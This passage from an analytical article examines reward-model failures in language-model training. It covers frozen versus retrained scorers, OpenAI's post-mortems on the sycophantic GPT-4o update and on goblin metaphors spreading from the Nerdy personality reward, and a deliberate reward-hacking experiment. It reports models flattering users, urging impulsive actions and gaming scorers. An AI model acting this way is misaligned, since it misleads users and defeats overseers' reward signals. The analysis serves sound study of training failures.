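ECHO's scores remain comparable throughout a run because the evaluator stays fixed and only the advice changes, but any fault in the evaluator passes to both models. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison for a developer deciding whether to retrain the scorer itself. Its scorer reads a mathematics answer alongside the correct one. With the scorer frozen, the mean reward jumped to nearly 1.0, while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy fell from 54.9 per cent before training to 38.9 per cent. With the scorer updated at every step, accuracy reached 58.0 per cent. Each update used an answer that a strict checking program had accepted and an altered version that it had rejected.

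The frozen scorer was 89.4 per cent accurate on a fixed benchmark, and the updated one stayed around 89.7 per cent. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have considered them equally good, even though the frozen scorer ruined the policy and the updated one improved it. Li and colleagues' critic still worked after it was frozen, perhaps because of its threshold or because it had learned from the policy's earlier outputs. No experiment has separated these explanations.

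A frozen scorer always gives the same results on a stored set, so the rescoring test cannot show that it has gone stale. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, found this in a model that generates and judges images. The frozen judge kept an AUC of 0.812 on a fixed set of images, while its rank correlation with outside scorers on the policy's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. A test for staleness therefore needs new outputs that have been scored independently.

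Retraining helps only if it brings in outside information. When Chen and Pan repeatedly updated their judge on its own labels, its agreement with the outside scorers recovered less each time, and the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. When the judge shared its changing weights with the policy, its AUC on the fixed set dropped to 0.630.

Even good retraining, like a changing rubric, makes the reward curve hard to read. Write $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ for the mean scores from the old and new scorers, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for the old and new outputs. The change in the log is

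$$\bar r_2(Y_2)-\bar r_1(Y_1)=\big[\bar r_1(Y_2)-\bar r_1(Y_1)\big]+\big[\bar r_2(Y_2)-\bar r_1(Y_2)\big]$$

If the old scorer gives the old outputs 0.60 and the new ones 0.75, and the new scorer gives the new outputs 0.62, the logged score rises by only 0.02. By the old scorer's standard the outputs improved by 0.15, but the new scorer rates them 0.13 lower than the old one does. Saving the old scorer is enough to calculate both differences, but the 0.15 may include gains from tricks that work only on the old scorer.

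*VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two judges. It trains driving models against a judge that is revised in rounds with human help, and measures progress with a separate, fixed judge that compares the model's reasoning with human-written references. Another revision of the training judge is considered when scores from the fixed judge stop improving or the two judges' scores show different amounts of improvement. Over three rounds, the average score from the fixed judge rose from 60.6 for the base model to 71.6. The fixed judge can become outdated too, but the policy does not train on its scores and so has less opportunity to learn its weaknesses.

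## Two OpenAI post-mortems: finding the reward component at fault

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had set out to study the reward, so they could log every reward from the first step. OpenAI has twice had to work backwards from an odd behavior in a released chatbot to the reward that had probably caused it.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

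GPT-4o's training combined many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

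Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, which is compatible with this explanation. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.20 lower than a frank one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 with both. Training then begins to favour the flattering answer, even if nobody has lowered the primary reward's weight.

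OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, flattery will raise both the training reward and the test score. The A/B result was therefore much weaker evidence of quality than it seemed.

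Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that users were more likely to return to this version daily. They point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

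OpenAI said it would change its pre-launch review by adding sycophancy evaluations, giving more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI had promised to change the reward itself by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither post mentions logging how much each component contributes to the variance of the total reward, which would have tested the diagnosis directly.

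### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and its successors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the second habit, in which models from GPT-5.1 onwards put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time, and a word can remain rare even after its use nearly triples.

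The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found where the words were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of the options, Nerdy, had a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who treats the world as complex and strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

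$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx78$$

This could have happened without a reward causing it, because the prompt encourages whimsical language and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. But the words had become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training for the personality was amplifying them.

### Comparing outputs to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to search outputs saved from reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared the scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with outputs containing the words scoring higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

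OpenAI gives no formula, but a natural one for the uplift from a word under reward component $k$ is

$$U_k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar r_k(x,\text{word})-\bar r_k(x,\text{no word})\big]$$

where each $\bar r_k$ is the average score of the outputs to task $x$ with or without the word. Comparing within tasks matters here for the same reason as it does with a critic's AUC. If a reward ignores the word but scores every story above every tax answer, and stories mention goblins more often, the pooled scores will show an uplift that does not exist within either task.

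The figure of 76.2 per cent is hard to judge without the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. A reward unaffected by the words would do that well by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. If OpenAI had compared ten such rewards, at least one would do that well about one time in eight. The evidence is stronger than this suggests because the Nerdy reward was already the main suspected cause. There may also have been many more datasets, which would make the evidence stronger still. The figure also doesn't show how large the uplift was.

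The comparison also doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins may also have been funnier, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playful writing. Researchers can separate these explanations by editing the answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping other features similar, and the preference model scores both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. For the Nerdy reward, one could replace "filthy little goblins" with an equally playful phrase about naughty schoolboys. If the score stayed the same, the reward favoured the playfulness, and it could still encourage some other tic after the goblins were removed.

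OpenAI's simpler comparison is still useful for predicting whether a word will spread, because a policy gradient makes a word more common if outputs containing it tend to score higher, whatever the reason.

### Why no metric spiked

OpenAI contrasts this problem with faults that show up as a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric. A small calculation shows why neither need occur. If a share $p$ of outputs contains the word and the uplift is $U$, the covariance between the word and the reward is $p(1-p)U$. For a policy that could move probability freely among outputs, the share would grow at that rate:

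$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,U$$

While the word is rare, its use grows exponentially. Half the uplift produces the same rise in twice the time, so a long training run can turn a very slight preference into a noticeable habit.

If the word raises the reward by 0.1 and spreads from 1 to 5 per cent of outputs, the mean reward in the log rises by only 0.004. With a reward standard deviation of 0.2, the word initially accounts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the reward's variance. Entropy would hardly change either, because the habit affects only a few words in a long answer.

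In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a similar fault. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found certain words. Because they logged the bonus separately, they could see that the policy began to exploit it at about step 116 on an instruction-following dataset and step 460 on a medical one. The total reward then kept rising, while the judge's score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

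The difference in timing may depend on whether the rewarded words tend to appear in successful answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of using them were about the same in successful and unsuccessful answers on the instruction-following dataset (an odds ratio of 1.09), but lower in successful answers on the medical one (0.57). Training for the task itself may therefore have discouraged the words in the medical run. The same pattern appeared across six runs with different bonuses, which is suggestive, but the sample is small. A reward for playful writing would not have discouraged goblins in playful metaphors in this way.

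Broad evaluations were unreliable in this experiment too. The instruction-following policy with the word bonus scored 27.3 on a strict test of following instructions, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, the policy with the bonus scored higher, at 9.5 against 8.5. A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than the accidental preference in OpenAI's reward, so the speed of these failures is weak evidence of how long the goblins took to appear.

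### How the words escaped the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written with the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from one condition to the other, which is plausible, though some other change in training could have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI reports none.

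OpenAI also describes how the habit can reinforce itself. Playful answers earn a higher reward and some of them mention goblins, so the policy learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the policy's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model learns the habit before reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found the habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

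Prompted partly by OpenAI's report, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such habits spread. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins or to show one of three other habits, each time under one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. They then measured how much more often a habit appeared under the training prompt than under others. The gap was larger when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default one, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A habit learned as "a helpful assistant" therefore tends to spread more widely than one learned in a very unusual role.

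These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they resemble the later part of OpenAI's loop more than the original reward. In a second set, Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then again under another prompt. The gap shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 points. The design partly explains this, since the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default, but reusing Nerdy outputs as general training data could teach the same default.

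OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the personality was retired. Nerdy responses had contained two thirds of those mentions, so most of the fall could have come from losing those responses, without any change to the model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never came with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention the creatures unless they were relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

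### A diluted reward and a misdirected one

The uplift formula also makes the difference between the two incidents precise. For a weighted sum of rewards, the uplift from any feature is

$$U_{\text{total}}=\sum_k w_kU_k$$

If the feature is flattery, OpenAI's diagnosis implies that $U_k$ was negative for the primary reward and positive for user feedback, and that the sum turned positive after the update. The primary reward still discouraged flattery but had too little influence. Increasing its weight, or reducing the weight of user feedback, should have helped.

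In the goblin case, the Nerdy reward was active and had a positive uplift. The other rewards were unlikely to penalize a harmless metaphor, so increasing their weights would at most have slowed its spread. A log of variance shares would not have raised an alarm either, because a personality reward is supposed to influence how the policy writes. The fault was mild overoptimisation within a component that otherwise seemed to work. OpenAI had to examine which outputs the component favored and then remove the component.

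A paired audit could have helped in both cases, but only once someone had chosen the feature to test. Automatically testing every word for an association with high scores would produce many false alarms, about 2,500 for 50,000 words at a 5 per cent significance level. In both cases, people noticed the habit first. Testers disliked the tone of the GPT-4o update, and a researcher had seen a few goblins.

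### How far to trust the explanations

Neither account gives the weights of the reward components, their variances within groups or the policy's entropy. The goblin report also omits the size of the uplift and how often the words appeared in absolute terms. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much of the GPT-4o update came from the primary reward before and after the change, or how strongly the Nerdy reward favoured goblins. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o failure an early assessment.

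OpenAI's admissions are easier to believe than its causal claims. A company has little reason to claim falsely that it lacked a sycophancy test or overruled its own testers. Outsiders can also confirm some of the facts. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) notes that Wired had reported the instruction about creatures the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

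The New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, partly supports OpenAI's diagnosis of the GPT-4o update. Staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the warning would then have been much more specific than a feeling that something was off.

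The changes OpenAI made in April cannot explain all of the sycophancy, although they may well explain why it became so much worse. OpenAI restored a version from late March and described its behaviour as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and those included the restored version.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which covers a different training mistake at OpenAI, distinguishes three ways to treat information that a company has not shared. A reader can assume that it supports the company, draw conclusions only from what is public, or assume that the company has chosen its evidence to persuade. Under the first approach, the goblin report is convincing. Under the second, it supports a link between the Nerdy reward and the words, but the cause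 of their wider spread is less certain. Under the third, it establishes little beyond what outsiders could observe. OpenAI added several missing facts to the report Redwood reviewed after Redwood asked about them, but it left out the scale of its reinforcement learning because that was commercially sensitive, as reward weights may also be.

Outside researchers may eventually be able to check such accounts inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards on site. But their access is narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees say the discussion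 of sycophancy took place.
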